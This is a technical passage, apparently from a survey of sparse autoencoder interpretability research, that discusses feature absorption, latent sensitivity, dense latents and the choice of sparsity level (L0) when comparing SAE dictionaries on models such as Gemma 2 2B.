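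$$\frac{4 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.994}{14} \approx 98.1\%$$

If the latent had the same precision but fired on every contract, the score would be 98.5%. Missing 60% of all contracts lowers its score by less than half a percentage point. Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages hardly helps, because the scores would then be 97.2% and 97.5%.

The misses have so little effect because only about one in 17 sets of ten random passages would include a contract on which the latent fails to fire. If contracts were ten times rarer, only about one in 170 sets would include one. The test is therefore least likely to reveal poor sensitivity in wide dictionaries, which have many latents for rare concepts.

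### Feature splitting

Measuring sensitivity directly requires a concept for which every case can be labelled. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the model's activations. They then searched the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents for latents that also detected first letters. Some clearly tracked a letter, but no dictionary's latents performed as well as the probes.

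A latent can miss cases because of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. In one dictionary of 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both have a clear meaning, and together they cover "starts with L", but each alone has low sensitivity to it.

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a sparse probe, a classifier that can use only $k$ latents. They start with the best single latent and add others one at a time. If adding a latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and later ones raised it by less than 0.01 each. They do not think such a split is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and some users may prefer the finer distinction.

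### Feature absorption

Absorption leaves gaps that are harder to describe. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of words beginning with S but fails on an arbitrary 5%, because other latents have taken over those words. Someone who reads only the latent's activating examples can't tell which words are missing.

Chanin and colleagues traced one such gap in a layer-3 dictionary of 16,000 latents. Latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". The language model can spell the word, and the probe detects the letter in its activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

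The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

To check that the model uses this "starts with S" component, Chanin and colleagues set individual latents to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the component from its decoder direction before setting the latent to zero, the effect almost disappeared. The letter information had moved to a latent that a reader would describe only as "the word short".

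### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Moving the information saves one active latent. In this simplified count, only two concepts matter:

| Word | Concepts present | Latents firing without absorption | Latents firing with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | starts with S | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | starts with S, the word "short" | 2 | 1 |

The reconstruction can be perfect in both cases. Chanin and colleagues prove this for two perpendicular directions of length one, here called $a$ for "starts with S" and $b$ for "short". A parameter $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has encoder direction $a - \delta b$ and decoder direction $a$, and the specific latent has encoder direction $b$ and decoder direction $b + \delta a$. The activation for "short" is $x = a + b$, which gives

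$$f_{\text{S}} = 1 - \delta, \qquad f_{\text{short}} = 1, \qquad \hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,a + (b + \delta a) = a + b$$

The reconstruction is exact at every $\delta$, but the two activations add up to $2 - \delta$. If $p_1$ is the share of tokens that are "short" and $p_2$ the share that are other S-words, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

$$p_1(2 - \delta) + p_2$$

Training therefore favours full absorption whenever $p_1 > 0$. If 5% of tokens had both concepts and 20% had only the general one, absorption would cut this sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

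The proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions. If they must have length one, the specific latent must fire with strength $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, under full absorption. That is still less than the total of 2 without absorption, so absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its $K$ places for another latent, which can lower the reconstruction error.

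Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small SAEs on artificial activations. With four independent concepts, the SAE learned one latent for each. When they changed the data so that a specific concept appeared only together with a general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing when both were present, and the specific concept's latent absorbed its direction. The same happened in a BatchTopK dictionary. When the general concept varied in strength, its latent sometimes still fired weakly, which they call partial absorption.

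This mechanism also suggests why width matters. A dictionary with no latent for "short" cannot absorb the letter S into it. As dictionaries get wider and add latents for individual words, the "starts with S" latent can lose more of its cases to them.

The word "absorption" sometimes refers to the opposite loss. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for specific concepts, such as apple and pear, that collapse into a general direction for fruit. In their model, $k$ specific concepts are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a detail of size $\alpha$. Specific latents reconstruct everything at a sparsity cost of $\lambda k$. A single general latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is the cheaper choice when

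$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and about 0.31 for five. With only one active concept, the general latent never gives a lower loss, because a single specific latent is just as sparse and also reconstructs the detail. This applies to "short", since a token is only one word at a time, so the specific latent remains and the general one does not fire on that word.

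### Absorption at different widths

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted such a word as a case of absorption only if another latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

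In *Gemma Scope*, the absorption rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher in sparser dictionaries. Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including ReLU dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and both ReLU and TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. Attempts to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B named, by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another, worked better with the narrower dictionaries.

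The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It can also be measured only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has copied the letter information to another token.

Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure to remove these limits. For each word, they add up how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, $C_{\text{main}}$, and how much the absorbing latents contribute, $C_{\text{abs}}$. If the main latents do not account for the full strength of the letter in the activation, the absorption score is

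$$\frac{C_{\text{abs}}}{C_{\text{abs}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

If the main latents contribute 3 units and other latents 1, the score is 0.25. The stricter measure would not count this as absorption, because the main latents still fire. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

By this measure, absorption on Gemma 2 2B got worse with every architecture as width rose from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, although only slightly with Matryoshka BatchTopK. It also got worse in the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B as width rose from 16,000 to 1 million latents. Automated interpretability scores rose over the same ranges.

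The revised measure requires less causal evidence. With the benchmark's settings, any other latent that fires and has a positive component along the probe's direction counts as absorbing, so some of the score may come from accidental overlap. Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole trend, at least between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, because the revised measure agrees with the causal one. Absorption results differed substantially on Pythia 160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling.

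Both measures also cover only 26 letters, so neither shows what share of a dictionary's latents have gaps. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the benchmark to families of concepts, but someone still has to choose the concepts in advance.

### Measuring sensitivity without a list of concepts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, start from randomly drawn latents instead. For each latent, they search 2 million tokens for text that activates it and collect 15 short examples. Ten are among the strongest activations, and five are drawn with probability weighted by activation strength. Each example includes the ten tokens before and after the one that activates the latent.

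GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then writes ten new texts that share the properties of these examples. For a latent that fires on "watermelon", it might write sentences about watermelons. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires. GPT-4.1-mini is not given a written description of the latent. In early tests, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

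A latent is scored only if it activates on at least 15 texts in the 2 million tokens and still fires on at least 90% of its own examples after they have been shortened. The second filter excludes latents that need a longer context, which would otherwise appear insensitive just because the texts are short.

#### Human validation

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable text. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare each of 102 texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where the text came from. All the latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9.

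| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the latent, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activated the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Raters therefore found the failed texts almost as similar to the examples as real activating text was. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the 24 real texts is about ±15 percentage points), and some raters were members of the research team. But the ratings were blind, and the raters clearly rejected texts for other latents, so they were not approving everything.

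Tian and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1-mini had copied the examples, which would make the test too easy. Generated texts shared a run of five or more tokens with an example in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples. Short contexts remain a weakness, since about 30% of generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the latent, and these texts failed more often.

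#### Interpretable latents with poor sensitivity

The most detailed results come from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of 1 million latents with an L0 of 107. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 passed the filters. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score and almost not at all with firing frequency, so the usual scores largely don't measure it.

Among the 2,061 latents, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but those counts are only about 6% and 2% of the interpretable latents. If a latent also needed a sensitivity above 0.5 to count as interpretable, the interpretable share of this sample would fall from 65% to 61%.

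Even the 6% is uncertain because each sensitivity score comes from only ten texts. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so chance may account for some of the 82. Chance is much less likely to explain the lowest scores. Eight highly interpretable latents did not fire on any of their ten texts, although three of them may have failed to fire because the texts began with the activating words.

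#### Results by width and architecture

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, drawing 2,500 latents from each. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of 1 million, so the average latent in the larger dictionaries missed about twice as many of the generated texts.

The decline remained after the team reweighted the latents to give every dictionary the same distribution of firing frequencies, so the extra rare latents in wider dictionaries do not explain it. It also remained when the team changed the cut-off for the shortened examples.

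The filters still limit the comparison. They excluded 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, so the comparison covers about half of the latents in the narrower dictionaries but only a fifth of those in the widest. The decline in sensitivity across whole dictionaries could be steeper if the excluded latents were less sensitive than the rest, or smaller if they were equally or more sensitive.

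The team also tested 112 dictionaries from the *SAEBench* suite, with about 1,000 latents from each before filtering. At an L0 near 80, sensitivity fell with width for all seven architectures. ReLU dictionaries had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia 160M, but the results were too noisy to firmly distinguish the other architectures from one another.

Sensitivity also fell with width for Matryoshka BatchTopK, even though its absorption scores got only slightly worse. Absorption may cause only part of the loss in sensitivity. The difference may also arise because absorption was measured on first letters, which are general concepts of the kind the Matryoshka loss protects, while sensitivity was measured on a random sample of mostly more specific latents.

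### Narrower concepts or unreliable latents

A latent that misses half of the text that fits its description may be working correctly if its real meaning is narrower than that description. In the contracts example, suppose that 420 of the 1,000 contract passages were about employment and that these included all 400 on which the latent fires. Its sensitivity to "employment contracts" would then be 95%, and the original description would be too broad. The two latents for "l" and "L" are a real example.

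Wide dictionaries are likely to contain more such latents, because splitting produces narrower ones. Fifteen examples may not be enough for GPT-4.1-mini to recognise a narrow meaning, so it could write texts that are slightly too broad. The human ratings do not rule this out, because raters saw one new text next to a few examples and could have missed a distinction that the language model makes.

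This defence works less well for the "starts with S" latent, which fires on words that start with S, except "short" and some others. Nobody would expect a concept with those exceptions. The dictionary as a whole may still represent the letter perfectly, so absorption matters less to someone who uses only the full reconstruction than to someone who monitors a single latent, for example to detect harmful requests.

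A sparse probe can help distinguish splitting from absorption. If a latent's meaning has only narrowed, adding one or two related latents to the probe should recover most of the broad concept, as it did for "L". If absorption has left many small gaps, each added latent should recover only one or a few words, so F1 would rise slowly.

For a latent without a labelled concept, an experimenter could collect texts that fit its description, show a judge some that activate the latent and some that don't, and ask the judge to sort new texts into the two groups. Accuracy well above 50% would mean that the latent follows a narrower rule that someone could state. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the latent misses texts arbitrarily or that the judge cannot see the rule. Running this test on dictionaries of 65,000 and 1 million latents would indicate how much of the fall in sensitivity comes from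 narrower meanings.

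## Results by sparsity level

Automated interpretability scores tend to be higher at a lower L0, when fewer latents fire on each token. But if L0 is too low, training may combine several concepts into one latent, and the usual scores may not detect this.

### What goes wrong at high and low L0

Raising L0 can lower reconstruction error by adding terms to each reconstruction, but many of the added firings are weak. If a TopK encoder outputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.5 and −0.3, going from K = 2 to K = 3 adds the latent at 0.4. A weak output like this often occurs on a token that only loosely resembles what the latent usually responds to.

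If a latent fires on 1,000 tokens and 900 fit its description, its precision is 90%. If a lower threshold adds 1,000 weak firings, of which 300 fit, precision drops to 60%, but the latent also fires on 300 fitting tokens it used to miss. The sparser setting therefore scores higher on precision, and the denser one scores higher on tests that penalise missed cases.

A higher L0 also makes it harder to trace a prediction to a few latents. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated how much each firing latent affects the model's score for the correct next token, and converted the effects into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. They then calculated

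$$r = \frac{e^{S(p)}}{\text{number of firing latents}}, \qquad S(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The ratio $r$ is the effective number of latents behind the prediction divided by the number that fire. If four latents fire with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the effective number is about 2.56, so $r$ is 0.64. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, for every encoder they tested, the effects became more evenly spread as L0 rose, most strongly with TopK. At a high L0, then, more latents fire and a reader can ignore a smaller share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the quality of the latents from this result.

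A very low L0 can also make latents harder to interpret. If a token carries two concepts but only one latent can fire, the SAE has to leave out one concept or represent a blend of both. Training often favours the blend because it gives a smaller reconstruction error, even though a separate latent for each concept would be easier to interpret.

### *SAEBench* from an L0 of 20 to 1,000

Karvonen and colleagues scored dictionaries with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, although earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. Based on their automated score, they conclude that a lower L0 often helps human interpretability. As with width, they plot the scores but don't give a table.

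The baseline from principal component analysis (PCA) is an extreme case of low sparsity, since nearly all of its components are active on every token. PCA uses as many perpendicular components as the activation vector has dimensions, so it reconstructs activations perfectly. However, its components are much less interpretable than the latents of the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries.

Other measures in the benchmark favour different L0 values:

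| Measure | What it tests | Where results are best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a judge can predict firing from a description | Often at lower L0 |
| Loss recovered | How well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions | Higher L0 |
| Feature absorption | Whether specific latents take over cases from general ones | Higher L0 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, but not its language | L0 above 400 |
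| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | L0 above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent identifies a labelled concept | Sometimes at moderate L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant trait, such as gender | Sometimes at moderate L0 |

Karvonen and colleagues did not expect RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation to favour such a high L0. They suggest that very sparse dictionaries have to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes it harder to change one concept without affecting others.

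They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise among all their measures, not as an estimate of the L0 with the most interpretable latents. They stress that no single value is best for every task.

#### How much the scoring method contributes

Part of the advantage of a low L0 may come from the scoring method. At a fixed width, a higher L0 makes the average latent fire more often, so it fires in more of the ten random passages that the judge sees. The table repeats the earlier width calculation with the same invented judge, but holds width at 65,536 and varies L0.

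| L0 | Random passages that activate the median latent | Expected score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 88% | 82.5% |
| 80 | 6% | 87% | 82.5% |
| 200 | 14% | 85% | 82.5% |
| 320 | 21% | 84% | 82.5% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 78% | 82.5% |

The expected score falls by about nine percentage points over the full range, even though the judge is equally good throughout. Between an L0 of 20 and 200, it falls by only about two points. A steep decline in score above an L0 of 200 is therefore weak evidence that latents become less interpretable, unless the decline also appears when the test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

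The JumpReLU study does not provide an independent check because its published human ratings combine latents from dictionaries with L0s near 20, 75 and 150. Its automated scores also pool dictionaries with very different L0s.

### Very frequent latents

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured firing frequencies on about 10 million tokens in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Even in the dictionaries with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents (under 80 per dictionary) were dense.

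Dense latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest. In sparser dictionaries (those with a lower L0), they were rarer and tended to be more interpretable. Their share came close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries.

The share of latents that fire frequently also depends on the encoder. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated dictionaries did, and JumpReLU had no more of them than TopK. With a 1% cut-off, gated dictionaries had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more at higher L0s. At an L0 near 70, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had a small, separate group of very frequent latents, while gated dictionaries had more latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens.

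The sparsity penalty may explain part of this, because L1 heavily penalizes a latent that fires strongly on many tokens, while a simple count of active latents does not. In the online discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that training JumpReLU with L1 would remove the very frequent latents. The team had not checked this, but had found that L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Goodfire chose an L1 loss in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* despite the better fidelity of newer encoders, partly because it was concerned about very frequent latents in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

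#### A rate weighted by firing

Dense latents hardly affect the share of interpretable latents, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one dense latent on average. They matter much more to someone who looks up which latents fire on a particular token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the average interpretability of uniformly sampled latents can therefore be misleading, since it does not penalise a dictionary for latents that fire often but are hard to interpret.

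One remedy is to weight each latent by its firing frequency $p_i$. Because the frequencies add up to L0, the weighted rate at pass mark $t$ is

$$R_{\text{fire}}(t) = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

The weighted rate is the share of all firings that come from interpretable latents. In a hypothetical dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 100, 75 dense latents that fire on 20% of tokens on average would account for 15 of the 100 latents that fire on a typical token. If none of these dense latents is interpretable and 80% of the others are interpretable at every firing frequency, the ordinary rate is about 80%, but the weighted rate is 68%.

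An experimenter can estimate the frequency-weighted share of interpretable latents by sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted shares would show whether a new encoder has more interpretable latents overall but still has a few uninterpretable ones that fire on most tokens.

### What dense latents represent

Dense latents may be a training fault, or they may represent information that the model uses on many tokens. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part of each activation that lay in the directions of the SAE's dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the directions of an equally large set of non-dense latents.

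At dictionary sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the first new SAE had almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still had many. If the training method produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in other directions. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. These results are good evidence that the model's activations cause these latents to be dense, although they do not show that each one has a meaning.

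#### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent $i$ by its best match among the others:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\;\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.95, their product is about 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the team found no such duplicates.

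A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs a pair of latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, at least one of the two latents fires on most tokens.

A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that dense latents span much the same space when training starts from a different random seed, but the individual latents differ. This could explain why a real signal produces latents that are hard to interpret. The space may come from the language model, while the SAE's directions within it are partly arbitrary.

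#### Known types of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then looked for functions of the dense latents in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They identified six types:

| Type | What it tracks or does |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | The topic currently active in a passage, with a different topic in each text |
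| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on which token comes next; some regulate the model's uncertainty |
| Alphabet | Raises or lowers the probability of next tokens that start with a given letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" or "in" |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most |

Context-binding latents are especially hard to describe. For example, one pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team amplified each latent in such pairs while the model continued a text, and a judge decided which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

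For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. This suggests that such latents affect the topic without having a fixed meaning, though Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a general meaning too abstract to recognise.

Most of these dense latents would do badly in an ordinary interpretability test. A judge who sees passages from many texts would not find a single topic for a context-binding latent, and the text before an alphabet latent fires may not contain its letter. Many dense latents can therefore have a function even though dense latents have lower interpretability scores. Testing their effects on the model's output would suit some of them better.

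Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. They mostly studied one width and one L0 per layer, but when they varied both for the PCA type, these latents neither disappeared nor became much more common.

*Gemma Scope 2* and other recent work add a training penalty on latents that fire very often. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected in a comment that the penalty may split a frequent signal into several rarer latents. Interpretability scores could then rise even as the dictionary matches the model's own representation of the signal less closely. A low L0 carries a similar risk, since the sparsest dictionaries may have few dense latents partly because their reconstructions leave out frequent signals.

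### The case for a correct L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that training an SAE at the wrong L0 produces incorrect latents, and that most published SAEs are too sparse. Most papers instead treat L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, with no correct value.

#### Why a low L0 mixes concepts

They prove that training favours mixed latents when L0 is too low. A simple case shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be two concepts with perpendicular directions of length one, and let only one latent fire per token. The second latent points along $b$, and the first is tilted from $a$ towards $b$ by an angle $\varphi$. If $P_a$ is the share of tokens with only $a$ and $P_{ab}$ the share with both, the average reconstruction error is

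$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = P_a \sin^2\varphi + P_{ab}\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi)$$

At $\varphi = 0$, where each latent represents one concept, the slope of the error is $-2P_{ab}$, so a small tilt reduces the error if the two concepts ever occur together. With $P_a$ at 20% and $P_{ab}$ at 10%, the best angle is 22.5 degrees. At that angle the latent represents both concepts, and the error drops from 0.10 to about 0.06.

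#### Experiments with known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the argument on artificial activations, where they knew the true concepts and the average number present at once, which they call the true L0. In their first model, five concepts each occurred 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One concept was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

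The latents for the other four concepts each included part of the first concept's direction, added if the concepts were positively correlated and subtracted if they were negatively correlated. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry contains a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction only because the two rarely occur together.

The five-concept model showed no mixing when the concepts were uncorrelated, but the proof requires only that two concepts sometimes occur together, which also happens when they are independent. The proof covers the stricter case of one latent per token, so it shows which direction training takes in that case but doesn't predict how much mixing a real dictionary will have.

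A larger model had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the true concepts and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents, so the correct dictionary would look worse in a plot of fidelity against L0.

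Whether L0 fell or rose during training also mattered. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to the true L0 of 11 still learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

#### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain parts of the same concepts, their decoder directions should be more alike. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the dictionary's $M$ latents:

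$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

In the artificial models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at or near the true L0, including when the concepts' directions overlapped slightly. To find a suitable L0 for a language model, an experimenter trains dictionaries at many L0 values and plots $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0. The recommended value is at the "elbow", just above the L0 where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise sharply as L0 falls.

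For BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three seeds per L0, the elbow was at an L0 of about 200 in both models. Sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks also worked best at about that L0. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

The agreement between the two measures is useful evidence because sparse probing uses labelled concepts and $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only the decoder. But sparse probing tests how well a small group of latents identifies chosen concepts, and neither measure shows how many randomly drawn latents are interpretable.

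The elbow is also easier to locate in some models than in others. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest point fell within that range, not at the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore consider the measure better for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. They recommend using it with other tests, and think it is most useful in fields such as biology, where labelled tasks may not exist.

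The claim that most SAEs are too sparse relies on a quick search of Neuronpedia, which showed that L0 values below 100 are very common, even for large models. But the evidence that such values are too low comes from a few layers of two small models. The elbow was at an L0 of 200 for 32,768 latents, and it may not be at the same L0 for another width, layer or model.

#### Conflict with the interpretability scores

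An L0 of 200 is above the compromise range of 50 to 150, and Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores often improve as L0 falls. Both results could be right, because the automated score is based on when a latent fires and depends heavily on strong activations. A latent could fire strongly on one recognisable concept while its decoder direction also contains parts of several others. The score probably doesn't reflect much of this mixing, since Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary whose decoder was constrained to stay close to random directions scored almost as well as a normal one.

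The damage would matter more for steering, which amplifies a latent to change the model's output. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that amplifying a mixed latent pushes the model towards combinations of concepts that never occur in its training data, which might explain some disappointing results with SAE-based steering.

Scoring the latents from their dictionaries at each L0, using equal numbers of activating passages and closely related counterexamples, could settle the conflict. If the share of interpretable latents also peaked near an L0 of 200, the compromise range would be too low for interpreting latents as well as for steering with them.

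### Why one L0 is not equally sparse at every width

Two dictionaries with the same L0 can differ in how often their latents fire, because the average frequency is L0 divided by width. At an L0 of 40, the average latent fires on one token in 410 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on one in 1,638 in a dictionary of 65,536. The wider dictionary would need an L0 of 160 to match the narrower one's frequency.

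Matching the frequency across widths is not necessarily fairer than matching L0. In the model with 50 concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained dictionaries of only 25 latents. They expected these to learn the 25 most common concepts, of which 7.6 were present on average, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near an L0 of 7.6. Doubling the width to 50 raised the best L0 by 45%, from 7.6 to 11. Keeping L0 fixed would have made one of the dictionaries too sparse or too dense, and so would doubling L0 along with the width.

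The best L0 rose more slowly than width because the added concepts were rarer. Language models probably have many rare concepts too, so the best L0 for dictionaries trained on them is likely to follow the same pattern, though the exact relation is unknown. Even at its best L0, the narrow dictionary mixed some concepts because it had too few latents to represent them all.

A comparison of widths can therefore depend on the L0 chosen for it. Suppose that two dictionaries both reach an interpretable-latent rate of 80% at best, the narrow one at an L0 of 50 and the wide one at 200. In this invented example, the rates fall off equally on either side:

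| L0 | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 62% | Narrow |
| 50 | 80% | 72% | Narrow |
| 100 | 78% | 78% | Equal |
| 200 | 72% | 80% | Wide |
| 400 | 62% | 78% | Wide |

Comparing dictionaries only at an L0 of 50 would suggest that greater width lowers the share of interpretable latents, while comparing them only at an L0 of 200 would suggest that it raises the share. Comparing each dictionary's highest share at any L0 would show no difference.

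In published comparisons, some rankings of encoders reverse as sparsity changes, although on measures other than the share of interpretable latents. In the *SAEBench* suite, Matryoshka BatchTopK did best on five of eight measures, especially at L0s between 40 and 200, but often lost its lead above 200. ReLU dictionaries did worst on several measures, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a concept with a single latent. Differences in fidelity between encoders were clear below an L0 of 100 and mostly small between 100 and 500.

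Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved alike at low L0, but that JumpReLU did much better on sparse probing at high L0. This may be because latents need different thresholds, which BatchTopK cannot give them. In a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 750, some latents appeared to fire too often and others too rarely.

### Choosing an L0 target

Comparing widths or encoders requires several L0 values, because a single value can favour either dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training new SAEs and their baselines at a range of L0 values between 20 and 200. The elbow results are a reason to extend the range to at least 300, so that it covers both sides of a possible optimum near 200.

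The choice of L0 for a single dictionary depends on how the dictionary will be used. An L0 of 50 to 150 is a defensible starting point for reading latents, and a higher value is worth testing for steering or for editing one fact without changing others. If $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply as L0 falls towards the chosen value, the dictionary is probably too sparse. When the right L0 is uncertain, the artificial experiments suggest starting training with a high value and then lowering it.

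Reaching a target L0 takes more care with JumpReLU than with TopK or BatchTopK. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that with the original JumpReLU method, L0 may hardly fall during the first billion training tokens. Someone who stops training before then could conclude that the sparsity penalty is too weak when the dictionary just needs more training.

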